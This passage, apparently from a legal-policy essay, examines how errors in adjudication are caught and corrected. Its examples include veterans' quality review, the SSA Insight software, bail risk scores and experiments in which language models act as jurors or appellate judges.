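Winkelman's method measures individual opinions, but a jury has to reach a verdict together. In *Measuring Fairness* (2026), Edwards points out that even a court that knew exactly how an error affected jurors would not know how it affected the chance of conviction. The same change in opinion can decide a close case but have almost no effect on a lopsided one.

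A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the court draws 12 jurors at random, whichever side has the majority at the start always wins, and a six-six split goes either way with equal probability. In each row of this table, the error persuades an extra 10 per cent of potential jurors to favour conviction:

| Jurors favouring conviction, without and with the error | Chance of conviction, without and with the error | Increase |
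|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 37% and 63% | 27 points |
| 60% and 70% | 75% and 92% | 17 points |
| 85% and 95% | Nearly 100% in both | Less than 1 point |

Edwards's own model is more realistic. It starts with a survey, half-way between an opinion poll and Winkelman's experiment, of people who could have served on the jury. It then calculates how many jurors are likely to favour conviction at first, allowing for the people the lawyers strike from the panel. Finally, it treats deliberation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, here the number of jurors who favour conviction. Jurors change sides, with probabilities based on decades of jury research, until they all agree.

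The model fits Rutledge's view that judges may look at the other evidence to see how close the case was. It doesn't resolve Scalia's objection in *Neder*, which was about who had the authority to decide.

Edwards applied the method to real trials with incompetent defence lawyers, coerced confessions, improper arguments by prosecutors and faulty instructions. He says it consistently reproduced the appellate courts' decisions. As with Winkelman's three cases, this is reassuring only if the courts were right, and Garrett's study of people cleared by DNA tests gives reasons for doubt. Edwards also founded an organisation that promotes this kind of research, so an independent test on cases he did not choose would help. He has made this possible by publishing the software. He concedes that some results will be too uncertain to settle a case.

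Testing every error on hundreds of people would be slow, and software might be a cheaper substitute. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested whether three AI language models from 2025 could stand in for people. They asked hundreds of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how incriminating four pieces of evidence were. They then gave each model these people's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked it to answer as those people would.

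On average, GPT-4.1's answers were off by 2.5 points, Gemini 2.5's by 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.4. The people differed from their own average by only 2.0 points, so guessing that average every time would apparently have been more accurate than using the models. The title refers to an early attempt in which a model, asked to invent a realistic juror, produced the manager from the television comedy *The Office*.

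Claude consistently rated the evidence as less incriminating than people did. A constant bias would matter less in a harmless-error experiment, because it would affect the versions with and without the legal error equally. But some of the models' errors were larger for certain groups, such as people with low incomes or less education, so a simulated jury's accuracy could depend on who is on it. Harrington and Stillwell got better results from an open model that they trained further on real people's answers. Developers have since replaced all three commercial models with much stronger ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what software could do now. The comparison with real people would be worth repeating before any court relied on simulated jurors.

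### Who won below

The decision under review may also influence reviewers. Appeals courts uphold the lower court in about 90 per cent of their decisions, and Guthrie and George suggested that a preference for leaving things as they are might be part of the reason. Researchers can't isolate this preference from court records, because the party who won at trial usually had the better case.

Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, tested whether a lower court's decision influences appeals apart from the merits of the case. He asked law students and political science students to decide appeals, and randomly varied which side had won in the lower court. The lower court's decision therefore carried no information about who deserved to win, but it still significantly affected the students' decisions. Edwards estimates that this "affirmation bias" may raise the rate at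 which appellate courts uphold decisions by as much as 7 per cent.

If that means 7 percentage points, the rate would fall from about 90 per cent to 83 per cent without the bias. Most of the high rate would still need some other explanation, such as weak appeals or the standards of review. But the difference would be large for the people who appeal, since about 17 in 100 would win instead of 10.

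The figure is an upper estimate from students, who have less experience than appellate judges and nothing to lose by a wrong decision. Three judges who discuss a case might correct one another's leanings, or might share them. "Bias" may also be the wrong word. A reviewer who must defer is supposed to favour whoever won in the lower court, so this effect is proper on findings of fact and a mistake only on questions the reviewer should decide afresh. To distinguish proper deference from bias, an experimenter would have to give some reviewers a question of law and others a finding of fact, and check whether the earlier result influenced only the second group.

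Winkelman and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling their mock jurors how the first trial had ended. An appellate court can't easily do the same, because the decision under review shows who won.

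## Software and people correcting each other in practice

American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). No agency could give every decision a second full hearing. Some check a sample instead, and the Social Security Administration uses software to check its judges' drafts. The roles are reversed in many criminal courts, where software scores a defendant's risk and a judge may overrule the score. In either arrangement, what a corrector can achieve depends on who knows the local facts, how wrong a decision must look before the corrector acts, and whether anyone has to heed the correction. A programme that relied entirely on people illustrates the last point.

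### Lawyers who checked the veterans' judges

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which ruled on Joshua Bufkin's claim, set up a quality-review programme in 1998. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. A team of full-time staff lawyers read a random 5 to 10 per cent of the judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. The programme officially aimed to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that the court above sent back.

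Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the reviewed cases were on average like the rest, so any later difference between the two groups must come from the review. Ho and colleagues compared the groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent their cases back. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the result. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, told Stanford News in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) that he had come to suspect "our work was not benefiting veterans".

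Over the same years the Board told Congress and the public that between 91 and 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, meaning that reviewers had found no error in them. This high pass rate helps explain the failure, because if 94 per cent of drafts pass, reviewers send memos about only 6 in every 100 and the rest go out unchanged. Even if judges had accepted every memo, the programme could have changed very few results.

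The reviewers passed so many drafts partly because they had a high threshold for reporting errors. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, describes the rules in place by then. Out of respect for the judge's discretion, reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". The chief and most of the team had to agree before anyone wrote to the judge. This is at least as deferential as clear-error review, but the reviewers had less reason to defer than an appeals court has. A veteran's file typically contains thousands of pages of exhibits, which a staff lawyer can read as well as a judge can. The judge had local facts only if there had been a hearing.

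When veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no error, the court above the Board still sent the cases back nearly three-quarters of the time. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement between the court and the reviewers, because veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions. The court also sends cases back for reasons other than a wrong result. GAO found that about three-quarters of the court's reasons were that the Board had not explained its decision adequately. Many cases go back because the lawyers on both sides agree that they should, before any judge has looked at them.

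Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, make a better comparison in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. They report that, in the same decisions, the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate. Because both read the same decisions, the selection of cases can't explain the gap, so either the court was far too demanding or the reviewers were far too forgiving.

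Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design. The people who looked for errors also produced the accuracy figure, so every error they found made the Board look worse. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, conclude that the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress and other outside bodies. An earlier audit, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), had concluded that the Board was understating its accuracy rather than overstating it.

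Judges were also free to ignore the reviewers' memos. In 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the Board's new appeals procedure, but GAO found that the Board did not track whether judges acted on the memos. By June 2024, according to a GAO update, judges had to state in writing whether they accepted a correction. The Board has refused to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike, arguing that pressure for consistency would threaten their independence. Nobody has repeated the comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases since the rules changed.

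### Insight

The Social Security Administration's disability programme has a similar structure and even more cases. If state officials have twice refused a person benefits, she can have a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges, who decides her claim afresh. The judge tells a staff writer the outcome and the reasons for it, and the writer drafts the decision. A claimant who loses can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the decision, and can then go to a federal court.

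Appeals Council staff developed a program called Insight that looks for mistakes in these decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work that began long before anyone at the agency was thinking about AI. Council members had turned the agency's policies into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Analysts then recorded, in a structured format, their reasons for sending cases back, which gave the agency data on where judges went wrong. Lawyers with technical training built the first version, and experienced staff labelled old decisions by hand to train it. The agency later spent millions of dollars turning the prototype into a system for thousands of users.

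Insight works in three steps:

1. It extracts the judge's findings and reasons from the text. This is easier than it would be with most legal writing, because disability decisions have to answer five questions in a fixed order.
2. It adds information from the agency's records, such as the applicant's date of birth.
3. It applies written rules and statistical models to look for about 30 kinds of problem.

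The problems are mostly departures from agency policy and contradictions within the decision. For example, if a draft relies on a regulation for people of a certain age, Insight can check the applicant's age. A draft might also contradict itself by finding that someone can't stand for long and then concluding that she can return to a job where she stood all day.

Insight flags possible errors but doesn't change decisions or recommend who should win. During drafting, a flag goes to staff at the hearing office, who can fix the problem before the judge issues the decision. On appeal, it goes to an analyst, who decides whether the error is real and recommends what the appeals judge should do. The threshold for raising a flag is therefore low, but the decision changes only if a person agrees. This arrangement suits the information available to the judge and the software. The judge may have heard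 the applicant describe her pain, while Insight uses only the written decision and the agency's data. It can't assess from these whether the judge was right to believe her, but it can detect that two paragraphs of the decision contradict each other.

The best figures on Insight's effects come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The appeals office had studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use Insight. The analysts used it in 55 to 60 per cent of cases.

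| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the analyst recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst because of poor work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average. These are large differences, but using Insight was voluntary. Careful analysts may have been more likely to try it, or analysts may have used it on cases that suited it. Either way, they would have had fewer cases returned even if the software had no effect. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, whereas the Veterans' Board had done so without intending an experiment.

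A second internal study looked at two of Insight's flags and found that they were correct more than 86 per cent of the time. That figure does not show how many errors Insight misses. One employee told the inspector general about a decision with legal errors that Insight had not flagged. Of the 274 users who answered the inspector general's survey, about 74 per cent found the flags useful and 20 per cent did not find them accurate. The agency's own policy office had not checked whether the flags matched its policies.

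The agency had hoped that better drafts would mean fewer cases sent back to the hearing judges. The inspector general could not tell whether this had happened, because the hearing offices had recorded how often staff used Insight but not what became of the decisions. The offices also at first required Insight only for decisions that gave applicants everything they asked for. Hardly anyone appeals those decisions, as Shavell noted, and the Appeals Council's own checks covered only 1.6 per cent of them in 2014 and 2015. Using software on them makes sense, but it will do little to reduce successful appeals by people who were refused. The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals. By February 2019 it was also saying that Insight could not guarantee fewer returned cases.

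Glaze and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about Insight, acknowledged three years later that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy were still "limited". The agency has kept it anyway. SSA (2024), a list of the agency's AI systems, describes Insight as software that gives staff at the hearing and appeals levels real-time alerts about possible problems. The federal data catalogue's entry *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, covers the data the software produces from hearing and Appeals Council decisions.

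### A trial with a proper control group

An experiment in Colorado gives a reason to be wary of the Insight figures. When someone claims unemployment benefit, an official may have to question both the worker and the former employer about why the job ended. Magesh and colleagues trained language models on the state's past claims to help with this. One model suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. Another drafted the questions, which the official was completely free to correct by editing, deleting or adding to them. The official and the software were working from the same claim file, so neither had local facts yet. The questions were meant to get those facts from the worker and the employer.

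The researchers randomly assigned real past claims to officials working with the models, officials working alone and the models alone. Quality-assurance staff then assessed the questions each group produced. The officials working alone did just as well as those working with the models, and just as quickly. By the standards agencies normally use, the system was still a success, because officials liked it and the questions it helped to produce were much better than those in the old files.

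The unaided group must therefore also have done better than officials had in their ordinary work, perhaps because they had more time or knew that someone would assess them. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the software with the improvement. The system may have made officials more consistent with one another, which has some value in a programme where the result can depend on which official handles the case. The trial used models that the state could run on its own secure computers, so it did not test what the strongest systems could do.

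Insight may still be useful despite this result, because it looks for errors in finished text, which is a different task from suggesting questions. But most of the evidence for Insight also comes from satisfied users and a favourable comparison with people who weren't using the software, and in Colorado that sort of evidence was misleading.

### Two thresholds in sport

The effect of a review threshold is easier to see in sport, where reviews take seconds and everyone can watch them. Football and baseball both use technology to correct officials, but only football's rule requires deference to the official's original call.

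In football, a video assistant referee watches the match on screens and may intervene only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed, mainly over goals, penalties, red cards and mistaken identity. The referee on the field makes the final decision, often after watching a replay at the side of the pitch.

Major League Baseball introduced its challenge system for the 2026 season. The umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, without help from the bench. Cameras track the ball, and a computer compares its path with a strike zone as wide as home plate, whose top and bottom are fixed percentages of the batter's height. The call changes even if the umpire was wrong by only a fraction of an inch. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

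| | Football's video referee | Baseball's challenge system |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | The video official | A player |
| Typical question | Was the contact a foul? | Did the ball touch the zone? |
| Threshold | Clear and obvious error | Any error |
| Who decides | The referee | The computer |

The rules differ because they deal with different kinds of questions. An umpire behind the plate has no useful information about the ball's position that the cameras lack, which removes one reason to defer to the umpire, and the position can be measured. Whether a tackle was careless is a judgment, and two good referees can disagree after watching the same replay. If the video official could intervene over every such disagreement, one person's opinion would replace another's, and the match would stop far more often. Football treats measurable questions differently. To check for offside,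 officials draw lines on the picture, and a few centimetres can cancel a goal.

Baseball also had to change the rule before a computer could apply it, because a reviewer that doesn't use judgment needs a rule that can be applied without it. The official strike zone runs from the hollow beneath the batter's kneecap to a point midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, and umpires had always applied it with some latitude. The computer's zone is based on percentages of the batter's height, which are easier to measure but don't produce quite the same zone.

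In the league's trial during spring training in 2025, players won about half their challenges, a far higher success rate than that of most appeals in court. This doesn't mean that umpires get half of all pitches wrong, because players choose which calls to challenge. A team can lose only two challenges, so players save them for calls that matter and that they think are wrong. The limit works like Shavell's fee for appeals, except that a rich team can't buy more challenges. In football the video official chooses which decisions the referee should review, so a referee who goes to the screen usually changes the decision. In both sports, as in court, the share of decisions overturned depends heavily on who chooses the ones to review.

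### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In many American courts the judge sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge may overrule a recommendation based on the score without finding it clearly wrong, which in the language of appeals means the judge decides de novo.

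In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) compare the information available to the software and to the judge. The software works from recorded facts such as age, charges and past convictions, which they label X. The judge has X as well, but may also notice useful information that nobody entered in the data, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, which they label U. Noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, may also influence the judge's decision without predicting anything. In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the local facts were always useful, but in a courtroom the judge is exposed to both U and noise, and a judge who overrules a score can't easily tell which of them prompted the decision.

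It is hard to find out whether such decisions help. If a judge releases a defendant scored as dangerous, researchers can see whether he is arrested again, but if the judge jails a defendant scored as safe, they can't see what he would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that the jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because that assumes the judge had no useful extra information, which is what they want to test.

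Courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random offer a way around the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge sees 1,000 defendants with the same score and jails 200 of them, and that 300 of the 1,000 would commit some kind of misconduct if all were released.

| How the judge picks the 200 to jail | Would have misbehaved among the 200 | Misconduct among the 800 released |
|---|---|---|
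| With useful extra information | 120 | 22.5% |
| At random | 60 | 30% |
| Misled by noise | 30 | 33.8% |

Researchers can therefore use the released defendants' record to tell how well the judge chose, provided that they know the figure of 300, which they can estimate from other judges' results. Since every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, the results of very lenient judges, who release almost everyone, come close to showing what would happen if everyone were released. Researchers extend the trend across judges to cover the few defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. This extrapolation is less reliable where no judge is very lenient.

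Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used random assignment in this way to study 62 bail judges. They compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. The shares had to match because a judge who jails more people will always have less misconduct among those released, even if the judge chooses badly. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most overruled it no better than at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better.

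Ten per cent of 62 is only about six people, and in any group of 62 a few will look skilful by luck. The researchers therefore looked for signs that the better judges were using extra information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how they went back to the case reports and collected facts such as aggravating circumstances, where the defendant lived and what a pretrial officer had recommended. They then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions with these facts included. The added facts made the better judges' decisions easier to predict but not the others', which suggests that the better judges were responding to them consistently.

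The two groups also reacted to different things. The better judges were less likely to release someone if there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail someone with an address in another state, although this barely predicted misconduct. An out-of-state address is easy to notice, and it is easy to imagine such a defendant never coming back.

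All of these facts were in writing. As far as the researchers could trace it, the better judges' advantage came from recorded information that the algorithm was not given, rather than from watching the defendant. This agrees with the lie detection experiments, in which a speaker's manner was of little help. But the researchers could test only what was in the files, so they would have missed a judge who was good at reading faces.

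### Contrary results

Even if nine judges in ten do worse when they overrule the software, other studies make it much less clear that courts would be better off forbidding them to overrule it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results of the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courts, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that adds up points for nine factors. Judges saw the score only in randomly chosen cases.

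The judges who saw the score followed it 70 per cent of the time, but they made no fewer mistakes about who would offend again than judges who did not see it. They may simply have agreed with the score in most of the cases where they followed it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and misconduct occurred in nearly 30 per cent. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them was about 4 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large improvement in bail decisions but not a modest one.

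Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the score's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. The score made more mistakes than the judges, and in particular it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, since they concern different software in different places. A score may rank defendants in roughly the right order and still produce too many recommendations for bail if officials set the cut-off too low. Someone has to decide whether a 20 per cent risk is high, because that can't be determined statistically. A judge who overrules such a recommendation may be correcting the cut-off rather than the prediction. In the study of 62 judges, by contrast, the researchers compared the judges and the algorithm at the same rate of release, which removes the effect of the cut-off.

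Ashesh Rambachan's results, published in 2024, fall in between. He reanalysed bail decisions with fewer assumptions about what the judges wanted to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. An algorithm did better than the judges if it replaced their decisions only where they made those mistakes. If it replaced all their decisions, whether it did better depended on how much weight one gives to jailing people who would have done no harm.

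Sentencing is harder still to assess, because a judge may depart from a score for reasons unrelated to risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score in Virginia that was meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from it, and their leniency tended to depend on the offender's age, marital status or job. A judge, and perhaps the public, may want leniency for a 19-year-old even if it raises the crime rate. Judges also departed from the score to give black offenders longer sentences, which is much harder to defend. The score's influence shrank over the years, contrary to the worry that judges will follow software blindly.

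Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions. The scores in use are also old technology, mostly simple sums of weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court system or parole board using modern machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board. These results are therefore weak evidence of how judges would respond to a much better adviser. But they do cast doubt on the assumption behind many legal rights to human review, that a person with the power to overrule software will generally use that power well.

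### Testing what a person adds

Comparing judges at equal release rates tests whether overruling the software helps. Researchers use another test to study where a judge's departures come from. They train a model to predict the judge's decisions from recorded facts alone, then substitute its predictions for those decisions. The predictions reflect how the judge usually weighs those facts, but leave out everything that varied from case to case for other reasons, including noise and any private information. If the judge's actual decisions lead to better results than the predictions, the private information helped more than the noise hurt, and if they lead to worse results, the reverse is true.

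In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges with a model trained only to imitate their decisions. The model reduced misconduct more than the judges did. The judges may still have known something useful, and a few may have known a great deal, but on average they would have done better by sticking to their own habits.

Kleinberg and colleagues also built an algorithm that predicts misconduct directly. In their simulation, it cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with the same amount of misconduct. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people charged with something minor and jailed low-risk people charged with something serious. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants.

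Laboratory studies can't test for private information in this way, since the volunteers usually see only the facts that the algorithm uses, while a real judge may know more. In one study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who received the algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. Without extra information, they could improve on the algorithm's predictions only by weighing the same facts better than it did.

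The results suggest that designers of such a system should ask people for information rather than a verdict. If a judge knows that a defendant has threatened a witness, the judge can record it, and the software's next version can take threats into account. Justice Blackmun wanted trial judges to put their knowledge of state law into written reasons for much the same purpose. Requiring reasons would also let people check later which ones were predictive, which an out-of-state address, for example, was not in the bail data.

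A model that predicts judges' decisions can also help people correct one another. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose using one to choose which decisions should be reviewed. The model estimates what share of a court's judges would have decided a case differently. If nearly all of them would have, the decision goes to other judges for full review. Those judges decide the case themselves, so nobody wins or loses because of a prediction. Laqueur and Copus prefer this to relying on filing fees, which favour people with money.

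Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers have time to read 50. If they choose the 50 at random, as the Veterans' Board did with its sample, they will see about five of the wrong ones. If the model can find a group of 50 in which 40 per cent are wrong, they will see 20. The agency would still need a small random sample, because it can't learn from the suspicious cases alone how many of the rest are wrong, or whether review does any good. Ho and colleagues could test the Board's programme only because the Board had picked its cases at random.

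The method can't find mistakes that most judges share. If nearly every judge on a court gives too much weight to an out-of-state address, the method will flag the decisions that weigh it correctly. It will also flag good decisions based on information that only the judge had, since they look strange to anyone without it. If a judge jails an apparently safe defendant after hearing him threaten a witness in the corridor, the decision will rank high on the list of suspected mistakes, and the reviewers will probably reverse it unless somebody wrote the threat down.

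## Experiments with AI as an appeals judge

Appellate judges work almost entirely from documents, which a language model can also read. A model therefore misses less of what the human judge knows in appeals than in most other judicial work, such as bail decisions, where the judge may have overheard a threat in a courthouse corridor. Researchers have mostly tested models on appellate work by giving them cases and exams prepared for people and comparing the results.

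### One crime, two defendants

The main comparison uses a war-crimes case. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges just under an hour to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was the most senior officer in the army of a country next to Bosnia. He had supplied an armed group in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers whose salaries his army paid, knowing that the group was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years.

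Both sides agreed on the facts, so the appeal raised a single question of law. Is it enough for a conviction that the defendant knowingly gave help that had a substantial effect on a crime, or must the defendant have directed the help specifically at the crime? The prosecution conceded that the court had to acquit if the law required "specific direction".

Each judge received one of four versions of the case, in which the defendant differed in ways that have no bearing on guilt. In two versions he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that he was sorry only that "too few" of his country's enemies had been killed. In the other two he was Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission.

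The versions also contained different precedents from the same tribunal. *Šainović* had rejected the specific-direction requirement after a long discussion, which supported the conviction. *Vasiljević* had included the requirement in a brief definition of aiding and abetting, which supported an acquittal. Law professors whom Spamann surveyed expected the precedent to affect the judges more than the defendant's character would.

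The study's *Online Appendix* lists 32 decisions, although later papers count 31 judges. This table shows how many judges upheld the conviction:

| | *Šainović* (supports conviction) | *Vasiljević* (supports acquittal) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Horvat | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Both | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 32 |

The professors were wrong, because the precedent made almost no difference, while the judges' decisions differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred experiments. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since their reasons support the opposite one, but correcting those entries still leaves a gap of about 40 points. The judges' written reasons dealt with precedent, the statute and policy. One judge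 mentioned Horvat's remorse but discounted it.

The true effect of the defendant's character is probably smaller than this. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reported results for 299 judges in seven countries, including the United States. Overall, judges upheld Vuković's conviction only 9 percentage points more often than Horvat's, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The precedent made a difference of 5 or 6 points, even though some judges outside the United States received a much stronger precedent, a disguised copy of the tribunal's real decision on the same facts.

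### The same appeal, decided by GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the American experiment with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the result with judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) had already reported the same pattern among 91 students at elite US law schools who decided the case.

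Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it outright to consider sympathy. Neither approach worked. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. (Another language model, Claude, wrote that summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.)

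Posner and Saran left open whether this made GPT-4o a better or worse judge than the humans. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner favoured the humans. He argued that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions and miss the experience and institutional pressures that shape real decisions. He pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly, and that few people would want them as judges.

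This argument works only if experienced judges depart from the law for good reasons, and the war-crimes case is a poor example of that. Vuković and Horvat had given the same help with the same knowledge. Remorse can justify a shorter sentence, but it doesn't change the definition of a crime. Among judges given *Šainović*, all seven upheld Vuković's conviction, while seven of eleven reversed Horvat's. None of them said that mercy justified the difference. Sympathy may not even explain the gap, because the two men also differed in nationality, and American judges may have had views about the sides in the Bosnian war.

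But it isn't clear that GPT-4o followed the law better, either. Courts are not bound by dicta, which are remarks that an earlier court did not need to make to decide its case. Of the nine judges who discussed *Vasiljević*, seven declined to follow it, and three of those called the passage dicta. A model that changes its ruling because of such a passage may be giving it too much weight. There is also no agreed right answer to compare with, since panels of the real tribunal disagreed about specific direction. The experiment therefore shows what influenced the judges and the model, but not which of them decided correctly.

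### Other cases and other irrelevant facts

A later experiment reproduced American judges' indifference to the law but not their response to sympathy. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a lawsuit over a car accident. For some judges the law was a rule, which settles the answer in advance, as a speed limit does. For others it was a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, which leaves more to the judge. Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did or that rules constrained judges more than standards.

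Posner and his collaborators have also tested models on a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. The law school does not name the models. This test is better evidence of correct decisions than the war-crimes case, at least where a rule dictates the answer, because under a standard two judges can disagree without either making a mistake.

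Models sometimes respond to facts that should not matter. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short invented cases. In one, employees sued a company for discrimination, and only the company's prestige varied. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much against the prestigious company as against the less prestigious one, compared with about 3 times in Liu's benchmark for people. The study was small, with one scenario for this trait and about ten answers from each model. A court might also have reasons to award more against a company that can afford it.

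Liu's models had to choose a sum of money without briefs or precedents, while GPT-4o had a full set of legal arguments and only two possible answers. GPT-4o may have ignored Horvat's remorse because the documents gave it plenty of law to apply. If so, it might be more easily swayed on questions that the law leaves open, such as the length of a sentence.

### Predicting a reversal

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict an appellate court's decision, which is different from deciding the appeal correctly because the court may be wrong. The dataset matches 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the appellate judgments that followed. A model receives the trial judgment and any new facts that emerged on appeal, and must write the appellate judgment, including whether to affirm or reverse. The main test uses 500 cases in which the appellate court affirmed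 and 500 in which it reversed, so a model that always gave the same answer would match the court half the time.

| Model | Correct on affirm or reverse | Quality of the judgment (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, working in four steps | 67.2% | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5% | 2.43 |
| Qwen3-235B, in one step | 61.4% | 2.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.8% | 1.79 |
| DISC-LawLLM, a specialist legal model | 35.2% | 1.91 |

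In the four-step version, separate copies of the model list the disputed issues, look up the relevant statutes, predict the result and write the judgment. It improved predictions for all three models Yang and colleagues tested it on. General-purpose models did much better than the two specialist legal ones. Some models did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because they often failed to give a clear ruling.

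A score of 67 per cent would be of little use in a real court, where reversals are much rarer. In the full collection, appellate courts reversed 10.7 per cent of the judgments. Suppose a model is right 67 per cent of the time about both kinds of case and reviews 1,000 typical appeals. It would correctly predict about 72 of the 107 reversals but also predict reversal in about 295 cases where the court affirmed. Only about one in five of its predicted reversals would be right. Someone who always guessed "affirm" would be right 89 per cent of the time.

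Even the 67 per cent may be too high, because the new facts come from the appellate judgment itself. A court that is about to reverse has good reason to set out the facts that justify reversal. If it writes that a receipt shows the borrower had already repaid the loan, the model can guess the outcome. A fairer test would use the documents the court had before it decided.

### Writing the judgment

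Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the quality scores in *AppellateGen*. Yang and colleagues asked four legal experts to score 50 of the cases as well, and the experts' scores correlated strongly with the model's. However, the model could rank the cases in the right order and still score all of them too high or too low.

An experiment in Poland gives a reason to worry about this. The National Appeal Chamber hears complaints from companies about how public bodies award contracts. Candidates for the Chamber must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. Their exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, followed by two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the 2025 exam. They gave the models considerable help, including a searchable library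 of statutes, commentary and past rulings. For the formal part of a judgment, such as whether the company had appealed in time, the models only extracted dates and other details, and ordinary software did the rest.

The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but the official examiners passed none of their written judgments. Karp and colleagues describe invented material, wrong citations and weak reasoning. They also had a language model mark the judgments, and its assessments often differed from the examiners'. Testing whether a model can write a sound judgment therefore still requires lawyers to read what it writes.

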